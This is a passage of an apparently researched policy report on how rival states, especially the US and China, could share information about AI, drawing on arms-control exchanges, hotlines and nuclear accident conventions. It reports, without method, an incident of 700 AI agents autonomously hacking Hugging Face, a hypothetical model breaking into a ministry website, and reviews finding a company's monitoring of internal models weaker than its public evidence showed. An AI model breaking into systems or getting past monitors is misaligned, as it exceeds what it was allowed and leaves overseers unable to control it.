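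SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cited American reluctance to open such programmes to scrutiny as an additional reason for the rejection. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) also pointed to American anxiety that even the fairly mild visits in the draft would expose biodefence work. These observers could not see the internal deliberations, but the timing is consistent with their explanation, since the Acronym Institute reported that officials had known about the coming article since May.

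The protocol might have failed anyway. Ward (2004) argued in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks were heading for deadlock because some states had always wanted to weaken the convention. Nobody found out whether the talks would have deadlocked, because the negotiators worked by consensus and one refusal was enough to stop them. CBW Events noted in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) that some delegates had wanted to continue without the United States.

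The secret projects also somewhat weakened the rule they were meant to respect. A European official complained that the projects would make it much easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefence, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. A government that trains an AI model to attack its own networks to find their weaknesses would have the same trouble explaining the model to a rival.

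Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began discussing verification again in 2023. CBW Events reported in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by August 2026 they had provisionally agreed on most of a draft report, but that Russia and Iran had raised objections and American delegates had questioned the words "legally binding". The last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. Even if members agree on the report, it would only make recommendations to a conference in 2027.

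### Armies and exercises in Europe

European governments began reporting their soldiers and tanks, which are easier to count than experiments, in stages. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act required notice of exercises with 25,000 troops or more, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The Soviet Union accepted inspections on its soil in an agreement at Stockholm in September 1986, a month after the Politburo overruled Marshal Akhromeyev's objections. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of data on forces. The current version dates from 2011.

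Under the Vienna Document, each member government sends the others a list of its land and air units every December, with their locations, personnel and major weapons. It must announce an exercise 42 days ahead if at least 9,000 troops take part, and invite observers if at least 13,000 do. Other members can inspect an area at short notice or visit a unit to check it against the declared figures. Between 1992 and 2012 they made an average of 90 inspections and 45 such visits a year, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*.

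The document also lets states keep a good deal secret. It leaves out most naval forces, and each state has to accept only three inspections a year. Inspectors cannot insist on entering "sensitive points", and the host decides which points are sensitive, although it is supposed to keep them few and small.

Governments could also avoid the thresholds. An exercise that begins without warning to the troops taking part is exempt from the 42 days' notice, and from 2013 Russia held a series of very large "snap" exercises. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for an exercise called Zapad, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers. NATO governments believed the true figure was several times higher.

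Forty-three members called for an update in December 2020. Russia had complaints of its own. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, wanted the document to cover navies and troops on rotation, and proposed inspections of American missile defence bases in Europe. It also suggested that Moscow could meet some Western concerns without new text by being more open about its unannounced exercises and letting observers see the major ones in full.

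In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask why Russian troops were gathering near its border. Russia did not answer, stayed away from the emergency meeting Ukraine called for 15 February, and invaded nine days later. Russia stopped sending its yearly data in 2023, though it has never formally withdrawn from the document.

### Photographs from the air

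The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let members check one another's written statements by flying over their territory and taking pictures. The visiting crew gave 72 hours' notice. The host's officers examined the aircraft and its cameras and came along on the flight, and the host could insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Both governments received the images, and every other member could buy a copy. The treaty gave countries without spy satellites a rare chance to observe other members' territory for themselves.

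Under the treaty, a host could turn an aircraft away from an area for flight safety but not for national security, so no base was off limits. The members protected their secrets by limiting the resolution of optical images to 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study the equipment on either. The host also had notice of each flight, so it could move or cover whatever it most wanted to hide.

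Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 observation flights. The diplomat von Arx (2012), writing in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* when the treaty was working better, described Open Skies, the Vienna Document and the treaty on conventional forces as mutually reinforcing parts of a "culture of openness".

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on observation flights. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and kept aircraft away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said Russia appeared to be using images from its own flights to plan attacks on infrastructure in America and Europe. Defenders of the treaty answered that Russia could get such pictures from satellites anyway.

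Russia then asked the remaining members, most of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass images of Russia to the United States. It was not satisfied with their replies and left in December 2021. The treaty remained in force for the other 32 states, although none of them had been the main reason for creating it.

The agreed image resolution was the same in 2020 as in 1992. If Pompeo was right about the danger, it came from Russia's new long-range weapons and a worse relationship, and negotiators could not have removed it by adjusting the cameras.

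### Counting missiles and warheads

New START, in force from February 2011, had the most thorough exchange of the four and the fewest members. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged full data on their forces. In between, they notified each other when a missile moved, left a factory or was about to be launched. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes a large shared database with the number, type and location of every item the treaty covered.

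According to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Every missile had its own identification number. On a typical visit, American inspectors arrived at a Russian base, received an up-to-date list of its missiles and the number of warheads on each, and picked one missile to check. The crew opened its nose under a cover, and the inspectors counted the objects on top. The Russians could not know which missile the inspectors would pick, so they had to keep the whole list accurate.

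The two governments did not tell each other how the warheads worked, what they were aimed at or where submarines were on patrol. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so each could compare the database with what its own satellites observed. According to buzb.uz's *New START expires*, they carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications, which works out at several a day.

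The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in New START for reasons largely unrelated to the inspections. He cited American support for Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reported that he also wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks. Washington called the suspension unlawful and began withholding its own data in return, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

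Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but each now had to rely on its own intelligence to check whether the other was doing so. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Inspectors used to count the warheads on a missile in its silo, which satellites cannot do.

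In June 2023 the United States and Russia agreed to keep notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 covered these notices, so they did not end when New START's own notifications did.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Twelve days later a senior American official denied that there was even an informal understanding to keep to the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

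### Do the exchanges create trust?

Supporters of confidence-building measures hope that regular exchanges of information make rivals less suspicious of each other. Sceptics think that good relations come first, because governments exchange information when they already get on and stop when they fall out. If the sceptics are right, an AI agreement between the United States and China would do little by itself to reduce suspicion.

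Much of the recent record supports the sceptics. The Vienna Document worked smoothly in the 1990s, when few people expected a large war in Europe, but its procedure failed when Ukraine needed an answer from Russia. Putin suspended New START over a war that had nothing to do with missile data. In biology, the Soviet returns of the late 1980s show that a government can dutifully take part in an exchange while lying throughout. Forms that most of the polled officials seldom open also seem unlikely to create much trust.

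But exchanges have also begun between governments that did not trust each other, and have continued after trust broke down. The Stockholm agreement came in 1986, before the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and three years before the Berlin Wall fell. In 1991 Hungary and Romania, which were quarrelling over the treatment of ethnic Hungarians, agreed to allow observation flights over each other's territory before the larger Open Skies treaty existed. American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's missile bases for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The number of returns filed under the Biological Weapons Convention has risen almost every year since 2017, while relations between the major powers have worsened.

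None of these examples proves that exchanging information built trust. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, which could explain both the Stockholm agreement and what followed it. Biological returns have risen partly because the secretariat has trained officials from 145 countries to fill them in. Nobody can test whether Europe would have been more nervous in the 1990s without inspections.

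The examples show that states can exchange military information without being friendly, which rules out the simplest sceptical view. The inspections after 2014 are the best evidence, because both governments continued them for years while agreeing on very little else. Each wanted to know how many warheads the other had and was willing to have its own counted in return.

These exchanges may be easier to understand without the word "trust". If both governments want to avoid a war, an exchange can correct a mistake, such as one army taking the other's exercise for an invasion, but it cannot restrain a government that has decided to start one. Russia had no misunderstanding to clear up in February 2022. The other members still learned something from its silence, though they had already learned more from American intelligence.

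By this standard, New START did well for nine years and the Vienna Document for about twenty. The biological forms are harder to judge because major powers have never had to use them to settle a serious suspicion. When Russia accused the United States in 2022, neither side's forms changed the other's mind.

### Missiles can be counted, research cannot

New START worked because missiles are large and each is in one place at a time. Negotiators could define, number and list them, and an inspector could check an entry in an afternoon. Big data centres could be listed and checked in a similar way, since satellites can already see them and an inspector could count the chips inside.

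A discovery in an AI laboratory has none of these properties. It may exist in one engineer's notes or on a thousand servers, and a government that leaves it out of a declaration is unlikely to be caught. The biological forms address a similar problem by asking about the resources behind the research, such as floor space, staff and money. These are reasonable signs of activity, but they become less reliable as research methods change. Experts told Shearer and colleagues that work which once required large amounts of a pathogen now needs very little, and that much important research takes place in lower-containment laboratories that the forms may miss. The forms have hardly changed since 1991 because changing them requires consensus.

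An AI declaration based on computing power would develop the same weakness sooner, because a fixed reporting threshold will miss important training runs once developers need less computation for them. A yearly form would also be out of date by the time states submitted it, because leading companies release new models every few months. States would therefore need a way to revise the form that no single member could block, which the biological convention has never had.

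Reporting rules for AI training would almost certainly have the same problems with thresholds as the Vienna Document. If governments had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, some developers would presumably stay just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵. A developer could also split a run into stages and count each one separately. Even reasonable exemptions could create loopholes. The Vienna Document exempted snap exercises from 42 days' notice because they are meant to be a surprise, but this let Russia keep its largest exercises out of the system.

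Open Skies may offer the most transferable idea. Its members agreed on how much detail an instrument could record and then allowed its use over any part of their territory, rather than arguing about which places were too secret to show. An AI equivalent would be a measuring device or test that both sides had examined beforehand and that revealed only the information they had agreed to share. This is harder than limiting a camera, because engineers knew in 1992 what a 30-centimetre image would reveal, and nobody can yet be as sure about the records of a training run.

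The number of members also matters. Most of the biological convention's 189 members have little dangerous research to report, and the forms include a "nothing to declare" box. Frontier AI is largely an American and Chinese business, so a two-sided exchange like New START would be more natural. But New START's two parties had very similar arsenals and had been counting each other's missiles since the 1970s, so they knew what information to expect. American and Chinese officials have no such history with AI, and American companies are ahead of Chinese ones.

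The information about missiles also belonged to the two governments, whereas most information about AI belongs to companies, so the biological forms are again the better guide. An official who has to ask laboratories for information, with no law requiring them to provide it, will send an incomplete return even if the government is fully willing to be open.

The fate of New START is a reason to keep simple notices separate from more ambitious promises. The launch notices had their own agreements, revealed very little and helped both sides avoid a catastrophic mistake, and they continued after the inspections stopped. If a requirement to give notice of dangerous AI incidents were one clause in a large treaty on limits, any unrelated quarrel between the two governments would put it at risk.

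## Which facts about AI research could be shared, and at what risk

The launch notices that continued after New START's inspections stopped pose little risk to the sender, because the receiver learns almost nothing about how to build a missile. Negotiators on AI would look for similar information, from which a rival could learn much about danger but little about engineering. But outsiders can rarely check the facts that are safest to share, and sharing the information that would settle most doubts, such as a model's weights, would give away the model itself.

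### What the proposals include

The 2021 CNAS proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre was mainly about armed forces. It called for standards for sharing information and giving notice about military systems that use AI, so that nobody would start a war by misreading what a machine was doing. It also suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially in the air and at sea.

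Two years later, the workshop hosted by OpenAI and Berkeley focused on general-purpose models, so its list included measures that draw on what developers know about their own models, such as published documentation and shared evaluations. The list did not include chip inventories or notice of training runs, although Shoker and colleagues noted that efforts to detect misuse had concentrated on hardware because software spreads so easily.

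Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which technical work rival states could do together. They compared four areas:

- methods of verifying claims about AI systems and data centres
- protocols, meaning written procedures and standards
- shared infrastructure, such as computers and testing software
- evaluations of what models can do

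They judged verification methods and protocols to be easier than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise governments to avoid the harder two.

Britain's most recent proposal covers one of the easier areas, technical standards. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office told a member of parliament on 3 December 2026 that the country's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The Foreign Office also mentioned four "guardrails" on which the prime minister wants international agreement, but it did not promise any exchange of information about particular models.

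### Eight kinds of information

Bucknall and colleagues listed four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could hurt a state. It could advance AI everywhere, which a government may dislike if it wants the gains for itself. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets that are not about AI, for example if two governments study how a model might attack computer networks and one of them has to describe its own networks. A rival could also use the work for sabotage, perhaps by hiding a flaw in software that both sides will rely on.

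These risks suggest a rough order for the information that states might share, from least to most sensitive.

| Information | What the receiver learns about risk | What it could exploit | How it could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies and oversight rules | What the developer has promised to test, and who can stop a release | Very little, except in military rules | Hardly at all without inside access |
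| Evaluation methods | How thoroughly the other side looks for dangers | Techniques for getting more out of a model | Try the tests on its own models |
| Evaluation results | What a particular model can do and where it fails | Evidence that an ability is achievable, and weak points in a deployed system | Repeat the tests, with access to the same model |
| Data centre and chip inventories | How much training the other side could do | Locations, security arrangements, shortages | Satellites, electricity use, inspectors |
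| Notice of large training runs | When a more capable model may appear | The developer's pace and efficiency | Partly, from electricity use and computer records |
| Safety techniques | Whether the other side can control its models | Gains in usefulness, and ways around safeguards | Try them on its own models |
| Training methods | What future models may be able to do | The method itself | Try them, at some expense |
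| Weights | Almost anything that testing can reveal | The whole model, without its safeguards | Run the model |

How facts about AI research rank by risk depends on their details. A finding that a model is very good at breaking into computers is more sensitive than a list of data centres that satellites have already photographed. Sharing a safety technique that its inventors have already published adds no risk.

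Even a state that received a model's weights, and could run any test on them, would not know whether the sender's army used that model or a different one.

### Policies, tests and results

Much of the information in the first row is already public. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that leading companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will look for dangers and what they will do about them. In 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under the industry ministry. Requiring states to exchange such documents would add little information, but a government would find it harder to disown a document it had officially sent.

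A rival would learn more from military oversight rules. If the United States and China want to show that humans are involved in major military actions, as Bessent said they had agreed, each could send the other its rules on who must approve a strike. Each would be somewhat reassured, but would also learn whose communications to cut if it wanted to stop the other's strikes.

Agreeing on common standards carries less risk of this kind, because the parties write down what they all already know. The danger is more commercial, because governments and companies often use standard-setting to favour their own industries, as Bucknall and colleagues observed.

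Sharing evaluation methods can be riskier than it looks, because a good test of a dangerous ability has to get the best performance out of the model, and the techniques for doing so can be valuable in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues gave the example of the instruction to "think step by step". Adding those words to a question made language models much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A test with a numerical score can also help someone who wants a model with the dangerous ability, because it shows whether each new version is getting closer.

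States can avoid much of this risk by sharing testing software without the sensitive test questions. Britain's institute has released a program for evaluating models called Inspect, and a foundation in Singapore has one called Moonshot. An international network of government AI safety institutes used both in a trial. Two rival states could agree on such a program and use it together to test whether models invent facts, while each keeps its own questions about pathogens secret.

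Test results are more useful to a worried government than research methods, but harder to trust. Developers usually publish them in a system card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, its limits and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. Shoker and colleagues liked system cards because they show what a model can do without revealing enough for others to copy it, but noted that outsiders would struggle to confirm the results. A card often describes the model before the last stages of its safety training, while the public can use only the later version. A rival might also exaggerate its model's abilities to deter an attack, or understate them to avoid alarm.

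Publishing honest test results for weapons could be dangerous. CNAS warned that AI systems can do very well in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. A test report listing the conditions under which an air defence system failed would be strong evidence that its owner had tested it properly, but an enemy could use the list to plan an attack.

States can share some lessons about military systems without revealing the systems' designs. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, after its Aegis combat system at first identified the plane as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly concluded that the plane was civilian but, according to Shoker and colleagues, did not speak up because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement. Any navy could learn from this that officers may trust a machine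 too much, without learning how the radar works. Shoker and colleagues wanted system cards for defence models to cover this risk.

### Sharing findings and declaring activities

The *Vincennes* lesson is a finding, something people have learned about how AI systems behave or how to make them safer. An inventory of data centres is a declaration of activity, a statement of what a state has or is doing. Transparency proposals often list findings and declarations together, but the two involve different risks and need different checks.

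A state that receives a research finding can often check it independently. If American researchers report that a certain kind of training makes models hide their mistakes, Chinese researchers can train a small model that way and see whether it does the same. They don't have to trust the Americans or visit them. But the Americans can't take the finding back if relations get worse.

A declaration of activities, unlike a research finding, cannot be confirmed by experiment. For China to verify that a company in Texas has 100,000 chips, somebody has to look. But the figure will be out of date in a year or two, and knowing it does not help anyone build a better model. A state that worries mainly about losing its technical lead should therefore prefer to declare activities, while a state that worries mainly about sabotage or air strikes might prefer to share findings.

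Declarations also make checking less intrusive. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training data. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model is an open-ended investigation, but if the developer has already declared a dataset, an inspector only has to confirm or refute the claim that the model was trained on it. New START's lists of missiles gave its inspectors the same advantage.

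Data centres are the most promising thing for states to declare, and the main risk comes from inspectors' visits. Bucknall and colleagues warned that an inspector who came to count chips could also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the building's security systems. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since an honest inventory would include any chips that had reached it despite American export controls.

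Notice of a training run could reveal more than its author intended. Take the hypothetical run described earlier, which used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 35,000 chips over 100 days. Suppose the notice gives those three figures. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so a reader can work out the average speed of each chip:

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (35,000 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

If the manufacturer rates the chip at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the developer is getting about 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. Competitors would like to know that percentage, because it measures how well the developer's engineers keep thousands of chips busy. A notice that gave only the total computation would not reveal it.

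The total training compute also would not reveal the model's design. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model with one trillion weights from 20 trillion tokens of data, or one with two trillion weights from 10 trillion tokens. The total and an approximate finishing date are probably enough to warn that a more capable model may be coming. Governments could also round the total, though this would make it harder to check.

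Checking is still difficult. Satellites may show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers. Bucknall and colleagues said that methods for confirming how chips are used were at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering.

Bucknall and colleagues thought developing those methods was one thing rivals could do together. Research into measuring computation doesn't make models more capable, and both sides are more likely to trust a tool they helped design. But one side might secretly build in a way to fake compliance. The proposed remedy is to publish the design and pay people who find flaws in it, which would make such a trick harder to hide but could not rule it out.

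### Does sharing safety research help a rival's AI?

Shoker and colleagues regarded safety measures and capabilities as separate, although governments that refuse to share safety research can argue that such research also makes AI more powerful. In their example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. Developers can make a model more capable without making it safer, so they should also be able to share safety measures without sharing capabilities.

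Some safety techniques also make a model more useful. One example, from Bucknall and colleagues, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one in each pair. Engineers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. It also makes the model better at doing what users ask, so a country that received the technique as a safety measure would also get a more useful product.

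This overlap is likely to matter more as models do more work on their own. A company won't let an AI agent run its accounts if the agent might delete them, and an army has similar concerns about weapons. Solving such a problem removes a reason not to use the system. Sharing some of the most valuable safety techniques would therefore speed up the recipient's use of AI, including its military use.

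Safety research can also expose weaknesses, including those in the security around a model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues thought states could agree on general standards for protecting weights, as they have for encryption, but that each developer's actual precautions had to stay confidential.

Defenders of cooperation can point to the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues noted that early versions of the lock were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

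That second condition is the difficult one for AI. An engineer can describe a bomb's lock without describing the bomb, because the lock is a separate part, but human feedback is part of how developers make the model. By this standard, programs that monitor a model from outside are better candidates for sharing than methods of changing the model. Bucknall and colleagues similarly thought that jointly testing such monitors carried less risk than jointly testing the models.

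Defenders can also argue that much of this knowledge crosses the border anyway. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 foreign co-authors on American papers about AI safety have come most often from China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China published a way to build much deeper neural networks, which greatly advanced AI around the world. A government gains nothing by withholding a published technique from its rival. However, this argument does not apply to unpublished techniques, which are the ones where a treaty would make a difference.

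The objection therefore applies strongly to sharing new methods that change how a model behaves, and much less to sharing policies, general standards, testing software and research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much a rival would gain in any of these areas, and left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. A government might reasonably share a technique that helps its rival somewhat if it expects the rival's models to be dangerous without the technique.

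### What readers miss in a redacted report

States that agree to share sensitive reports would probably black out parts of them first. This can mislead readers. One example comes from dealings between Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier AI.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on the risks from its own models, with sections on how the company monitors models that its staff use internally, on barriers that block some of the models' actions, and on the limitations of both. METR's reviewers read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker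 than the public evidence suggested.

A second case concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its public report, Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with all of this, but readers could not tell how close the figure was to two or how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

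In both cases the full version was more worrying than the public one. Two cases from one company don't establish a rule, but the pattern could plausibly hold elsewhere, because the same information can be both alarming and exploitable. A detailed account of how a monitor failed helps anyone who wants to get past it, and evidence that AI is speeding up research can show competitors how to speed up their own. An honest official who removes only what a rival could exploit will therefore tend to remove the bad news.

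A rival government that understands this will be suspicious of a redacted report. It may even assume that every gap hides something terrible, as American officials did when Iraq kept weapons inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces.

METR's partial solution is to explain how redaction has affected its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. By contrast, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard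 to describe without revealing what they covered.

These statements help only readers who trust METR, and Anthropic had some control over what METR published. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

A British House of Commons committee asked for the full assessment of Anthropic's research, but the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the material, but not keeping it from a committee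 that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Britain is a close American ally, and Anthropic already lets the British AI Security Institute work on the safety of the company's models. A Chinese request for the same pages would raise a national security objection in addition to the company's commercial one. If the United States and China wanted to exchange redacted reports with statements like METR's, they would first have to agree on a reviewer to read the originals.

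## Warning another government of an AI incident

Officials can take weeks to agree on a redacted report, but a warning about an incident is useful only while the recipient can still act on it. A government therefore has to decide within days or even hours what to reveal.

In the earlier example of an American model that breaks into a Chinese ministry's website, someone at the company has to notice the break-in and tell the American government. Officials have to decide that it is serious enough to report, agree on a text and send it. Someone in Beijing then has to read the message and reply.

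### Where an alert can stall

The company may not notice the break-in. Developers let many copies of a model work for hours without a person watching, and a copy that has gone outside its test may leave records that look much like the other copies'. Many agents can take part in one break-in. In July 2026, 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Detection is even harder when a developer has published a model's weights, as many Chinese companies do, because neither the developer nor the Chinese government can see what other people's copies are doing.

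Once the company knows about an incident, it has reasons to delay reporting it. Engineers want to understand what happened before they describe it, lawyers worry about lawsuits, and managers worry about customers. Unless national law requires a report, the company may decide not to tell anyone about a minor incident. Lim and Kok noted that private companies had no part in the alert system that the United States proposed to China.

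Officials who receive a report then have to judge how serious it is, usually before they know much. They may not know, for example, whether a model inside a ministry's network read one page or copied a whole database. If the threshold for warning the other government is high, they will tend to wait for more facts, but if it is low, they will send many notices about minor incidents, and the recipients may stop reading them carefully. American and Russian officials handled several notices a day under New START, but those were about missiles, and both sides knew exactly what each notice meant.

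Every agency that sees the draft warning may want to remove something. American spies may be using the same flaw to get into the same ministry. The Pentagon may be using the model. Government lawyers may object to any phrase that admits responsibility, and the company may object to a description of its test.

Governments can clear a warning faster if they agree on a form in advance. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, staffed day and night, to exchange fixed-format notices about missiles. An official who fills in a date, a place and a type of event needs approval for much less text than one who writes a letter to a rival government.

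A warning sent to another government may not reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's north coast. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. A warning about an AI model would similarly have to get quickly to the engineers who run the ministry's website.

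The last stage is the reply, and the record between Washington and Beijing is poor. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. China's defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for it. If Beijing treats answering as a favour, it may not answer in the crises when a reply is most needed.

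### Hotlines and nuclear accidents

Berkowitz noted that some people have likened the new channel between the United States and China to the Cold War's "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took half a day to arrive, and in June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". The link used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave translators time to get the words right. The messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve.

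Each government promised to keep its end of the hotline working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any. Leaders used the link when they saw a reason to. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, for example, the United States explained its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean so that the Soviet Union would not misread them.

The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War introduced the duty to send a warning. Under Article 2, the United States and the Soviet Union must notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident, or "any other unexplained incident", that might set off a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 applies the same duty to notify when a country's missile warning system detects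 unidentified objects, or when something interferes with the system, if this could lead to war. Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of missile launches that go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country.

Article 5 of the 1971 agreement lets each government choose whether to send or request information about less dangerous incidents. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages.

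The word "unexplained" in the 1971 duty is useful for AI because it requires officials to report an incident while engineers are still trying to understand it, when the other side is most likely to guess wrong. If the duty covered only accidents, officials could wait until engineers had confirmed one. The duty is otherwise very narrow, since it applies only if there is a risk of nuclear war, and each government judges that risk for itself.

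The nearest precedent for warning other governments of an AI accident at a company is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear power station more than a thousand kilometres away. The Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. The convention was adopted five months later and took effect in October 1986.

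The convention applies to accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of people or companies under its jurisdiction. If an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, the government must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then send any information it has that would help them limit the harm, including the likely cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather and the measures taken to protect people. The notifying state can provide this follow-up information in confidence. Every party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours, and must answer further questions as promptly as is reasonably practicable.

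Nuclear weapons are not on the convention's list of facilities and activities. Article 3 covers them only by implication, since it provides that states "may notify" others of accidents not on the list. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China declared that they would report weapons accidents too, but these declarations are voluntary. The list does include any nuclear reactor "wherever located", so the duty to notify covers a submarine's reactor but not a warhead on board.

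Negotiators could draw a similar line for AI, with notice compulsory for commercial models and voluntary for weapons. They would soon have to decide which rule covers a commercial model running inside a weapon. The submarine doesn't raise this problem because its reactor and warhead are separate objects.

| | 1963 hotline | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention | US-China channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
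| Duty to send a warning | None | Yes | Yes | None published |
| Trigger | Leaders decide | Listed events that could create a risk of nuclear war | Release that could matter for safety in another state | "Incidents", undefined |
| Required content | None | Notice of the event | What, when and where, then details that help limit harm | None published |
| Contact | Heads of government | Mainly the hotline | Named offices, reachable at all hours | None published |
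| Military systems | Not addressed | Nuclear weapons and warning systems | Reactors yes, weapons voluntary | Not addressed |

A treaty obligation to warn other states does not guarantee a warning. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals, most probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government sent a notification. The amounts over Europe were too small to harm anyone, so even if Russia had admitted the release, it might have argued that the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents did not apply. Other countries could at least detect the ruthenium, but a break-in by an AI model may leave nothing that a third country could measure.

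### The channel between Washington and Beijing

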